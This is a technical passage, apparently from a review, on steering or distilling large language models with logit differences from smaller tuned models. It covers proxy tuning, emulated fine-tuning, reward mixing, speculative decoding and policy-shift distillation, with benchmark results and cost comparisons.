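They also tested a safeguard against the problem seen in contrastive decoding, where very unlikely tokens can get a huge boost. The safeguard ignored the difference between the large and small base models for any token outside the small post-trained model's most likely choices. The strictness of the cutoff made little difference:

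| Share of probability covered by the likely tokens | Errors per answer | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 95% | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 90% | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 80% | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a mild improvement, but two of the three cutoffs increased the number of errors. Unlikely tokens are a more serious problem when the log-ratio is the only score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a reward to find the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens, and had to reduce the influence of unlikely tokens to get usable rankings.

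### Mixing rewards at run time

Rewards can be added together, so one recipient can use several source pairs. Mitchell and colleagues trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with DPO, one on comparisons of helpfulness and the other on comparisons of harmlessness. They then combined the two implicit rewards:

r = λ r_help + (1 − λ) r_safe

With λ = 1 the model is steered only toward helpfulness, and with λ = 0 only toward harmlessness. Changing λ moved the model smoothly between the two without further training. Using the 70-billion-parameter base model as the recipient improved the whole range of trade-offs, giving more helpful answers at the same rate of harmful ones.

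A smooth average can hide odd individual answers. *PARM* (2025), which trains a single reward model that takes the desired trade-off as an input, gives the example of a question about committing insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model began to list ways to do it. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused and warned of fines and jail. With equal weights, it still gave an unsafe answer, offering steps to reduce the risk of getting caught.

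Developers can also adjust the strength of a single reward. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows that multiplying the implicit reward by α gives the model that training with a penalty of β/α would have produced, so doubling the logit difference is like halving the penalty. This lets developers try different penalties without training a model for each one. The result is exact for complete answers from an optimally trained pair, but approximate when applied token by token.

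When the recipient is the base model that both source pairs share, its probabilities cancel out of the mixture. This leaves P_help^λ × P_safe^(1−λ), so the base model no longer has to run. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a general method for any number of objectives. The method avoids the intractable sum by looking for the single best answer instead of sampling, because the sum is the same for every answer to a prompt and doesn't affect which answer is best. Finding the best answer still takes too much computation, so in practice the method chooses the best token at each step.

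Shi and colleagues compared the method with averaging the weights of the separately trained models. With equal emphasis on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, mixing the probabilities gave 12.8% more reward overall. They explain this by proving that the weights of the optimal model for a mixture of rewards don't have to lie between those of the individual models. Retraining for a specific mixture sometimes did even better, as with harmlessness and humor, but it requires a new training run for every mixture. Reward models graded the responses automatically, and the researchers caution that a higher reward score doesn't fully justify a method.

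Mixing also works across model sizes. In *PARM*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned Llama model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) guided the same model with reward models of the same size and reports better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than *PARM*.

### Speeding up generation

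Running three models for every token is slow, so Mitchell and colleagues used speculative decoding, a standard technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. It suits up-scaling because the small post-trained model usually gives nearly the same probabilities as the full combination. In one answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the two differed mainly at a few points, including the number of calories.

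The procedure has three steps:

1. The small post-trained model writes a block of tokens by itself.
2. The two base models each process the whole block in one pass, which provides everything needed to compute the combined probabilities at every position.
3. The program samples from the combined probabilities and keeps the draft up to the first disagreement. There it uses the token from the combination and starts a new block.

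The output is identical to that of ordinary up-scaling. The table shows tokens per second for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model up-scaled with the 70-billion-parameter base:

| Block size | No drafting | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | 6.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| ELI5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 |

Blocks of eight were fastest, at nearly 2.5 times the original speed on ELI5. Longer blocks waste more work when an early token is wrong. Up-scaling with drafting was also faster than running the large chat model by itself, which produced 9.3 tokens per second on ELI5. That comparison favors up-scaling, though, because the small chat model could also draft for the large one.

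### Training the reward directly

The other way to reduce the computation is to replace the source pair with a single model. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output the reward directly. The network scores every possible next token, as a language model does, whereas an ordinary reward model in preference training gives one score to a complete answer.

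Training adds the reward network's scores to the log-probabilities of a frozen base model, applies softmax, and updates only the reward network so that the combination better predicts the next token in the example answers. The data and the loss are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Afterwards, the reward network can guide any other base model with the same vocabulary.

Chijiwa and colleagues prove that the new combination will behave like the original one if the two base models give similar probabilities and no token's reward is extremely large compared with the average. This guarantee is modest because it covers only new base models that differ little from the old one, and people usually replace a base model to get a better one.

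The experiments used reward networks and ordinary fine-tuned models, both trained on Tulu v2, a set of instructions and responses, using small models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. These were then applied to larger or newer models. Portable reward tuning was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning on grade-school math and instruction following. In one example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model answered a math problem with just the number 18. With a reward from a 1-billion-parameter model, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 21.

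The savings depended on the models:

| Time per token (milliseconds) | Llama 2, 7B source and 13B recipient | Llama 3.2 1B source and Llama 3 8B recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient alone | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Portable reward tuning | 27.8 | 22.7 |

Training takes somewhat more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because the frozen base model also has to run. For one image classifier, each training step took 30% longer. A bigger limitation is that developers have to choose this method before they fine-tune, whereas emulated fine-tuning works with the thousands of post-trained models that already exist, as long as their base models are also available.

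The method also failed in one coding test. With rewards from a 1-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model, the 7- and 10-billion-parameter base models scored lower than they did without any tuning. Chijiwa and colleagues think this happened because the small model had barely improved at coding during its own training, so its reward added noise to models that could already write better code.

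## Proxy tuning: steering a large model with a small tuned one

Proxy tuning adds the logit difference z⁺ − z⁻ from a small source pair to a large recipient's logits z at every token, usually with α = 1. Emulated fine-tuning uses the same per-token formula, but Liu and colleagues arrived at it without the reward theory. They used it to measure how close steering brings a large base model to its own post-trained version.

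The same sum also gives a small tuned model the benefit of a larger model's pretraining, so proxy tuning can be judged against two baselines, the large base model and the small tuned model. The large base model barely follows instructions, so it is easy to beat. A harder test is to beat the small tuned model, which anyone using proxy tuning already has and could run alone with much less compute.

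### Llama 2 steered by a 7-billion-parameter pair

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. Their tests included AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 open-ended instructions, where the score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen contains lists of hateful remarks for the model to continue or decline. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its open-ended score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. The table shows the results at 70 billion parameters, with the gap closed calculated from the scores:

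| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B base, steered | 70B chat | Gap closed by steering | Gap closed by 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |
| ToxiGen (toxic replies) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |

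Liu and colleagues report an average of 88%, with individual figures from 53% to 121%. The three highest come from tests that mainly measure whether the model acts like an assistant, by answering the question, refusing to continue hateful text or correcting a false premise. The two lowest come from tests that depend more on working out or recognizing the right answer.

The 7-billion-parameter chat model alone closes 76% of the gap, so the 70-billion-parameter model adds only about 12 of the 88 percentage points that proxy tuning closes. Adding the larger model helped most on GSM8K, where it raised the small model's score from 23.0 to 32.0. The gap may also be smaller than the base model's scores suggest, because the prompts included no worked examples, and a base model can fail a problem it could have solved if the prompt had made the task clearer.

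Steering closed 77% of the gap on GSM8K and 82% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA for the 13-billion-parameter recipient. The 70-billion-parameter recipient scored higher but closed less of its gap, because scores from direct post-training rose even more with size. On GSM8K, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters added 5.6 points with steering and 19.4 with direct post-training.

The steered model beat the 70-billion-parameter chat model on open-ended TruthfulQA because more of its answers were truthful (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that steering preserves knowledge that direct training can damage. However, the 70-billion-parameter chat model did much better than the steered model on the multiple-choice version, and even the 7-billion-parameter chat model beat the 70-billion-parameter one on the open-ended version. The steered model's result may therefore reflect the small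 model's wording more than the large model's knowledge.

The subtraction captured the effect of different prompts as well as the effect of training. The chat model received its usual chat formatting and, on TruthfulQA, a standing instruction to be honest and avoid false information, while the two base models received only the plain question.

Raising the strength α from 0.2 to 2 steadily made the 13-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA answers more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) introduced a method that adjusts the strength during generation. It closed 72.9% of the gap to a fully fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 when using a tuned model of 1.1 billion parameters, and 96.4% when using one of 7 billion. These were improvements of 6.5% and 3.8% over proxy tuning with α fixed at 1.

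### Code and single tasks

Proxy tuning did worse with code. Liu and colleagues used a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on general code and then on Python. The scores show how often at least one of ten attempts passed the tests:

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B base, steered | 65.7 | 42.8 |
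| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B base, steered | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Both steered models improved on their base models, but only one of their four scores was higher than the small code model's, and by just 1.8 points. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems from Stack Overflow, the 70-billion-parameter model combined with the code model scored lower than the code model alone.

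Liu and colleagues think that a larger model's general pretraining doesn't help once a model has specialized. Size did help when the large model had also trained on the code, as the 70-billion-parameter code model scored 20 points higher than the small one on CodexEval. The difference between two general-purpose base models apparently doesn't capture what a larger model would learn from that training.

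Fine-tuning for a single task transferred better. The researchers trained separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions and on GSM8K's training problems. On the trivia questions, steering raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 45.2 to 62.7, almost matching the 63.1 from direct fine-tuning. On GSM8K, steering raised its score from 9.6 to 53.9, compared with 67.9 from direct fine-tuning. The small tuned models scored well below the steered model, with 55.8 on the trivia questions and 40.6 on GSM8K.

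Some of this gain came from learning the expected format. The GSM8K training solutions put the final answer after four hash symbols, and more than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions did the same, though the large models had never trained on the GSM8K solutions. The logit difference can evidently turn a very unlikely token into the most likely one.

### Which tokens change

To see where steering had the most effect, Liu and colleagues took each token the steered 13-billion-parameter model chose and compared its probability under the steered and base models. In the equations of the model's GSM8K solutions, steering raised token probabilities by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign and 0.056 to the right. The left side sets up the calculation and the right side gives its result, so the researchers conclude that steering contributes more to reasoning steps than to factual statements.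 But the left side also determines the correct result, so the base model may already give that result a high probability. This would leave less room for an increase and could explain part of the difference.

On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most included "Here", "Additionally", "There" and "While", typically in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "While some people may". Others came from phrases used to decline to answer ("I cannot provide") or correct the user ("is a common myth"). *Diff Mining* (2026) uses similar rankings to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning. It collects the tokens with the largest logit changes across many contexts and can separate them into clusters that reflect different training effects.

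Steering changed the base model's top choice for only 13.5% of tokens on GSM8K, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm and 24.6% on ToxiGen, most often near the start of the answer. Steering only the first few tokens didn't work well because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

Reinforcement learning seems to change even fewer choices. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, took 50 math solutions from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way and fed them to its base model one token at a time. The base model's top choice matched the next token 95% of the time. The mismatches came mainly at points where the trained model checked its work, went back or tried another approach. (Whether such patterns make alignment superficial is a separate question.)

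### Transferring long reasoning

A small number of changed tokens can still lead to a very different answer, since a single "Wait" can start a new line of reasoning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* describes ThinkLogit, which applies the proxy-tuning rule to this kind of reasoning. The recipient was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The guide was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. AIME and AMC are math competitions:

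| Test | 32B base | 1.5B guide | 32B base, steered | 32B trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
| Average | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

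The steered model scored 7.5 points higher than the base model, a relative gain of 21.5%, which closes 30% of the gap to direct training. It beat both the base model and the guide on every test, although it led the guide by only 0.4 points on AIME 2025.

The gain on science and code is the most convincing evidence that the two models complemented each other, because the guide was much weaker on those tasks than the model it steered. Longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers forced a model to continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, its answers got longer but fewer were correct.

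Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the steered model's score from 22.5 to 35.8 on AIME 2024 and from 62.2 to 69.9 on AMC. This comparison leaves out the larger guide's own score, so it doesn't show how much the 32-billion-parameter model added.

Ouyang and colleagues do give the guides' scores in their experiments with reinforcement learning, which used the same rule and the same 32-billion-parameter recipient:

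| Guide | MATH500: guide alone | MATH500: 32B steered | Gap closed | AIME 2024: guide alone | AIME 2024: 32B steered | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 76.3 | 79.0 | 82% | 15.6 | 16.4 | 54% |
| 14B | 78.2 | 80.7 | 95% | 14.4 | 18.3 | 62% |

The directly trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.3 on MATH500 and 27.6 on AIME. Steering nearly matched direct training on MATH500 but not on AIME, and the steered model scored only 1 to 4 points higher than its guide alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter guide closed 40% of the gap on MATH500 and 38% on AIME, though it had trained with a different prompt format, which probably reduced its effect.

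ThinkLogit was also sensitive to its settings. In the first version of *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, the steered model scored 62.2 on AMC with α = 1, compared with 57.2 for the base model. It scored well below the base model with α = 0.5 (36.6) and α = 1.5 (41.9), and also fell below it when steering began immediately instead of after the first 100 tokens (50.9). The smooth trade-off on TruthfulQA evidently doesn't carry over to reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens.

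Some failures came from the model losing track of its own long reasoning. In one problem, two players take turns removing tokens from a stack. The model correctly worked out that a stack of 21 was winning for the player to move, but then listed 21 among the losing positions. The error broke the pattern the model needed, and it went back to checking stacks one by one until it ran out of space.

The researchers tried to improve the guide by training it with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers in which either the guide or the large model was right and the other was wrong. This taught the guide to correct the large model's mistakes without overriding its correct answers. The average gain over the base model rose from 21.5% to 24.2%. All the pairs came from math problems, and the coding score fell from 54.1 to 52.4.

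### Models with different vocabularies

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes the need for a shared vocabulary by applying the rule to bytes, the units computers use to store text. Every model then assigns probabilities to the same 256 options, plus a few special markers.

A model gives probabilities for tokens, but the text so far may end in the middle of one. If it ends in "hypot", the model might be writing "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse", and there may be several ways to divide either word into tokens. The method, ByteSampler, lists the token sequences that could cover the text so far, leaves out any that the model's tokenizer would never produce, groups the rest by their next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Here "hypothesis" would count toward "h" and "hypotenuse" toward "e". The logarithms of these sums replace the logits in the proxy-tuning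 rule.

The researchers used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and its instruction-tuned version to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model:

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | OLMo 2 instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The GSM8K result is better evidence for steering than the one with Llama 2. Both models were given five worked examples, which showed the base model what to do, and the combination still beat each of them by more than 20 points. The MMLU gain is less impressive than it looks. Lin and colleagues measured the same base model at 66.8, so its 27.8 here probably reflects trouble with the question format, and steering may mostly have fixed that. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended instructions, the combination did no better than the small model alone.

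Generating text one byte at a time is slow because each character takes at least one step, and a token of English text averages about 4.5 characters. ByteSampler works with the tokenizers of most recent open models, including Llama 3, Qwen and DeepSeek, but not with those of Llama 2 or Gemma.

ThinkLogit uses a method that takes less compute but is less exact. It matches each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other, and does this only once, before generation. With this matching, the Qwen guide improved models from three other families on MATH500, by as much as 25.9 points for LG's EXAONE.

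*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and Liang, 2026) avoids logits altogether. It trains a small model to take turns writing parts of a solution with a frozen copy of itself, then replaces the copy with a stronger model. Because the models exchange only text, their vocabularies don't need to match. The method improved accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, within and across model families, though the benefit varied with the settings.

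### What it costs to run

Each new token takes three forward passes, one through each model. The compute for a pass is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. Two 7-billion-parameter models therefore add about 20% to the compute for a 70-billion-parameter recipient, but they more than double the compute for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Generation was slower than with an ordinary tuned model because Liu and colleagues ran the models one after another. It took about 1.5 times as long at 70 billion parameters and 2.4 times as long at 13 billion. In a trial with the models running in parallel, the steered model was about as fast as a tuned one, but it used three GPUs instead of one.

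Much smaller models can supply the difference for some purposes. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the same rule to keep a model from using information that postdates the period under study. It reports strong results even with trigram models, which predict each token from only the previous two and take almost no compute.

ThinkLogit takes longer mainly because its answers are longer, rather than because of the extra passes. Steering reduced the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, and the average answer on AIME 2025 grew from 1,103 to 5,977 tokens, so each answer took about seven times as long to generate. A model trained directly to reason at length would also have to write long answers.

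### Steering a model through an API

Proxy tuning needs the recipient's score for every token in the vocabulary at each generation step. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because the two differ only by a constant that softmax cancels. Commercial APIs often provide far fewer scores.

Liu and colleagues used proxy tuning to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news articles and applied the resulting change in its scores to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they were limited to multiple-choice questions, which required scores only for A, B, C and D. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the updated small model scored only 37.2%. The test was favorable because the researchers had found the articles by searching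 for the test questions.

Access to the large model during training can also help. Ordinary proxy tuning trains the small model alone, although its scores will later be combined with those of two other models. Consistent proxy tuning instead trains it on the error of the whole combination, z⁺ + α(z − z⁻), while keeping the other two models fixed. This requires the large model's scores for every training example, which is expensive through an API.

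Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replaced most of these calls with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values from similar examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Their method has three steps:

1. Select a small set of training examples that differ from each other in both their content and the small model's predictions.
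2. Get the large model's logits for these examples and fit the Gaussian process to them.
3. Train the small model using the Gaussian process in place of the large model, and call the large model only when the prediction is too uncertain.

The table shows average accuracy on 11 classification and question-answering datasets:

| Small and large model | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Plain proxy tuning | Gaussian process | Large, tuned |
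|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

For Llama 2, the method used 1.38% as many calls during training as consistent proxy tuning, which scored 86.4. After training, the method still needs the large model's logits for every question.

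Plain proxy tuning did worse than the small tuned model alone in all four cases, and for Qwen3 it also did worse than the untuned large model. As with code, adding the difference between two untuned models didn't help a small model that had already specialized. The Gaussian-process version fixed most of this, but it beat the small tuned model by less than 2 points in three cases and did slightly worse than it with Mistral.

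It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the large model's knowledge. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the method still worked well when the Gaussian process was fitted to the large model's logits for only 2 of 8,551 training examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process had captured a rough pattern in the large model's outputs and that errors in its predictions made the small model's training more robust.

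## Training a larger model on a small model's policy shift

Proxy tuning runs three models for every token. The alternative is to train the recipient to approximate the combined probabilities by itself. This adds a training run, but the recipient then runs alone at its normal speed.

Several groups published versions of this idea in 2026, mostly to transfer the effects of reinforcement learning on math problems. This training takes a lot of compute because the model generates many long answers, and the only feedback on each is whether the result was right. A small model can generate answers with less compute, so the aim is to run reinforcement learning on the small model and transfer the effects to a larger one.

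### On-policy distillation

These methods build on on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation a student model trains on text written by its teacher, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation trains it on its own text instead:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its own probability for each token.
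3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise.

The student gets feedback on every token as a reward of log P⁺ − log P, where P⁺ is the teacher's probability for the token and P is the student's. Maximizing the average reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from student to teacher. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) notes that training on the student's own answers reduces the risk of moving it far from what it would normally write.

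A student that matches its teacher perfectly is only as good as its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student to match a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3 on AIME 2024. The student's score fell from 56.7 to about 50.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, separated the useful part of the teacher's signal from the rest. If P⁻ is the teacher before reinforcement learning and P₀ is the student before distillation, the reward at the start of training is

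log(P⁺/P₀) = log(P⁺/P⁻) + log(P⁻/P₀)

The first term is the change reinforcement learning made to the teacher. The second is the difference that already existed between the two models, and it would pull the student toward the teacher's original behavior even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing.

### Direct On-Policy Distillation

Direct On-Policy Distillation, the method from Feng and colleagues, keeps only the first term. They call it the policy shift, since researchers in reinforcement learning call a model's output probabilities its policy. Training maximizes

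E[log(P⁺/P⁻)] − β KL(P ‖ P₀)

This is the preference-training objective with the source pair's implicit reward as the reward. With β = 1, the optimal P is exactly the distribution that emulated fine-tuning aims for. In practice, the method credits each token only with its own log-ratio, not those of later tokens, which brings it closer to proxy tuning's token-by-token version. It also uses only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, so very unlikely tokens can't get a large boost.

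When Fu and colleagues removed the penalty from their similar method, the recipient scored zero on all eight math benchmarks. The right β varies between pairs because the size of the log-ratio depends on how far the original training moved the source model. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust β during training, raising it by 1% when the average reward is positive and lowering it by 1% when it is negative.

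Their main source pair was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and a version of it with further reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B source (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (transfer) | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 4B (transfer) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
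| R1-Distill-7B (transfer) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

All three recipients improved, including two that were already better than the trained source model. They gained less than the source did, as expected for models that started much higher. A second source pair, trained with a different recipe, gave similar gains of about 5 to 11 points on AIME 2024.

The Qwen3 recipients did not become noticeably more like the source model. Their most likely tokens still overlapped little with the source's, which is evidence that they were not simply imitating it.

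Training used only the first 2,048 tokens of each answer, but it also changed how the model wrote much later in long answers. Extending the limit to about 6,000 tokens lowered the average score on the two exams from 48.8 to 45.6. A likely reason is that the later parts of a larger model's answer are unfamiliar to the small models, so their log-ratio there is large but unreliable.

The subtraction also helps when the teacher is the larger model. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student's math average rose from 34.8 to 51.0 with ordinary on-policy distillation, and to 54.6 with the difference between the teacher before and after post-training. On coding, a Gemma 4 student's score fell with both methods, from 55.2 to 36.9 with ordinary distillation and to 49.5 with the difference.

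Most of these tests involve a single question and answer. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies students that learn to use tools over several turns. Ordinary distillation on simulated household tasks cut one student's success at customer service from 41.5% to 6.6%, largely because the student began calling tools before the customer had answered its questions. The researchers then used the teacher's policy shift only to choose which tokens to train on. Leaving out the 5% of tokens with the lowest shift raised customer-service accuracy from 11.5% to 29.9%, but made training on the household tasks somewhat less effective.

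### Compute compared with direct reinforcement learning

Raising the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 48.3 to 58.3 took about 4 hours on 8 A100 GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with another project that needed at least a week of direct reinforcement learning on 32 A100s to reach a similar score. But the 4 hours don't include training the source model, which has to be done once.

A fairer test counted the compute used to train the small model. The researchers trained R1-Distill-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps, transferred the shift from five checkpoints to R1-Distill-7B, and compared the results with direct reinforcement learning on the larger model. From the 600-step checkpoint onward, the transfers scored higher on AIME 2025 than the direct run had after the same elapsed time. The full 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the large one, so transfer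 needed about half the compute.

In a smaller test, training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the policy shift from 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the 1.7-billion-parameter version brought it to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score as direct training.

The savings depend heavily on the models. When Fu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter source and an 8-billion-parameter recipient, a training step took 23.2 minutes on the source and 24.8 on the recipient. Training the source for 500 steps took 193 hours, and the transfer took another 25. Training the recipient directly for 400 steps took 165 hours. The transfer saved time only if at least two recipients used the same source pair.

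### Which differences transfer

In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues tested which source pairs work, using the same objective with β fixed at 1. The recipient in the table is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 18.43 before training. Scores are averages over eight sets of math competition problems.

| Source of the difference | Source score, before → after | Recipient after transfer |
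|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 100 steps of reinforcement learning | 17.82 → 39.91 | 40.85 |
| Qwen3 4B, 500 steps | 17.82 → 44.71 | 45.27 |
| Qwen3 4B, 1,200 steps | 17.82 → 50.10 | 46.61 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 17.82 → 36.03 | 36.62 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 8.92 → 25.15 | 28.21 |
| Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B, no task training | 8.92 → 17.82 | 21.85 |
| Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 14B, no task training | 17.82 → 19.54 | 18.45 |
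| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B, no task training | 1.79 → 18.43 | 26.66 |

The source trained for 1,200 steps gained 32.28 points, and the recipient gained 28.18. The transfer was large, but the recipient still ended 3.5 points below the source, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. Anyone who already had the source would have done better to use it directly.

The low starting scores also probably make the transfer seem to add more new ability than it did. Qwen3 can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first, and these scores match the mode without it. On AIME 2024, Heo and colleagues measured the 8-billion-parameter model at 28.3 without reasoning and 76.0 with it. The 1,200-step transfer raised the score to 70.0, so much of the gain may come from getting the model to use reasoning it was already capable of.

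Wu and colleagues conclude that differences from training on the task transfer well, whether the training was reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, while differences from model size alone transfer weakly or not at all. In their best control, they subtracted the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 from two versions of the 4-billion-parameter one, with and without reinforcement learning. The two differences would change the recipient's probabilities by similar amounts, a KL divergence of 0.35 with the training and 0.42 without. But the recipient gained 25.9 points from the difference that included reinforcement learning and 3.4 from the one that didn't.

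This shows that a large change in probabilities is not enough. It is less clear that task training makes the difference, because the pair with task training also had a much larger gap in math scores, 35.8 points against 8.9. Across the pairs tested, that gap had a correlation of 0.96 with the recipient's gain. The last row of the table also fits poorly with the conclusion that task training matters. It uses two models of about the same size but from different generations, which had a gap of 16.6 points and raised the recipient's score by 8.2. Reinforcement learning on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with a gap of 16.2, raised it by 9.8.

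The score gap isn't a complete explanation either. Training from step 100 to step 500 raised the source's score by 4.8 points, and training from step 500 to step 1,200 raised it by 5.4. Transferring only the first change raised the recipient's score by 9.6 points, while transferring only the second raised it by 25.0. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the later training changed the source's most likely tokens. The later steps may have continued to push toward the same style of reasoning, which the recipient had yet to learn.

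They also tested whether the subtraction itself helped. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the 500-step source raised the recipient to 42.30, while training on the difference raised it to 45.27. Imitation alone therefore gave most of the gain, because this source was already far better than the recipient.

### Which recipients benefit

A difference that helps one model may not help another. Wu and colleagues applied four source pairs to six recipients. Qwen3 recipients gained 9.8 to 29.1 points in every case. Recipients from the older Qwen2.5 family gained at most 2.7 points from the three pairs made entirely of Qwen3 models, and their scores sometimes fell.

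Qwen3 recipients gained even when their probabilities were furthest from those of the untrained source, so that distance didn't predict whether the transfer worked. Changing the subtracted model, the "before" half of the pair, to a Qwen2.5 model did help, and the three Qwen2.5 recipients gained 6.7, 2.3 and 5.8 points. Wu and colleagues describe this as rescuing the transfer, though the best of the three still scored only 9.1. Math training can improve these models far more. Skywork-7B, which was built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 43.9.

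In the failed transfer to Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy rose on the training problems but stayed near zero on the test problems, so more training probably would not have helped.

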